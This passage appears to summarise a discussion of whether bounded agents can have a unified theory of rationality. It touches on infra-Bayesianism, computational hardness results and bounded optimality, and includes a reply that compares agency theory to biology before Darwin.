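Infra-Bayesianism gives the commenters some support, since it began as a response to a flaw in Bayesian learning and includes Bayesian updating as a special case. But relaxing the limits on an agent's computing power raises different problems. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness results suggest that no single efficient learner will cover even modest extensions of their problem, and in Russell and Subramanian's framework the best program can change when the machine gets faster. These results are about algorithms, so one definition of rationality might still apply to every machine while recommending a different program for each.

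A third reply comes closest to answering Wyeth's argument. One participant agreed that bounded agents won't have a complete and elegant theory, but argued that a far deeper understanding than anyone has now could still be possible. A laptop's operating system has to be complicated because it handles a keyboard, a screen and a network, yet its design principles make it much easier to understand than unstructured machine code. Biology could have seemed well organised after Linnaeus classified the species, but Darwin's theory was still to come. Wyeth suspects that the theory of agency is already more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he doesn't know the history well enough to be sure.
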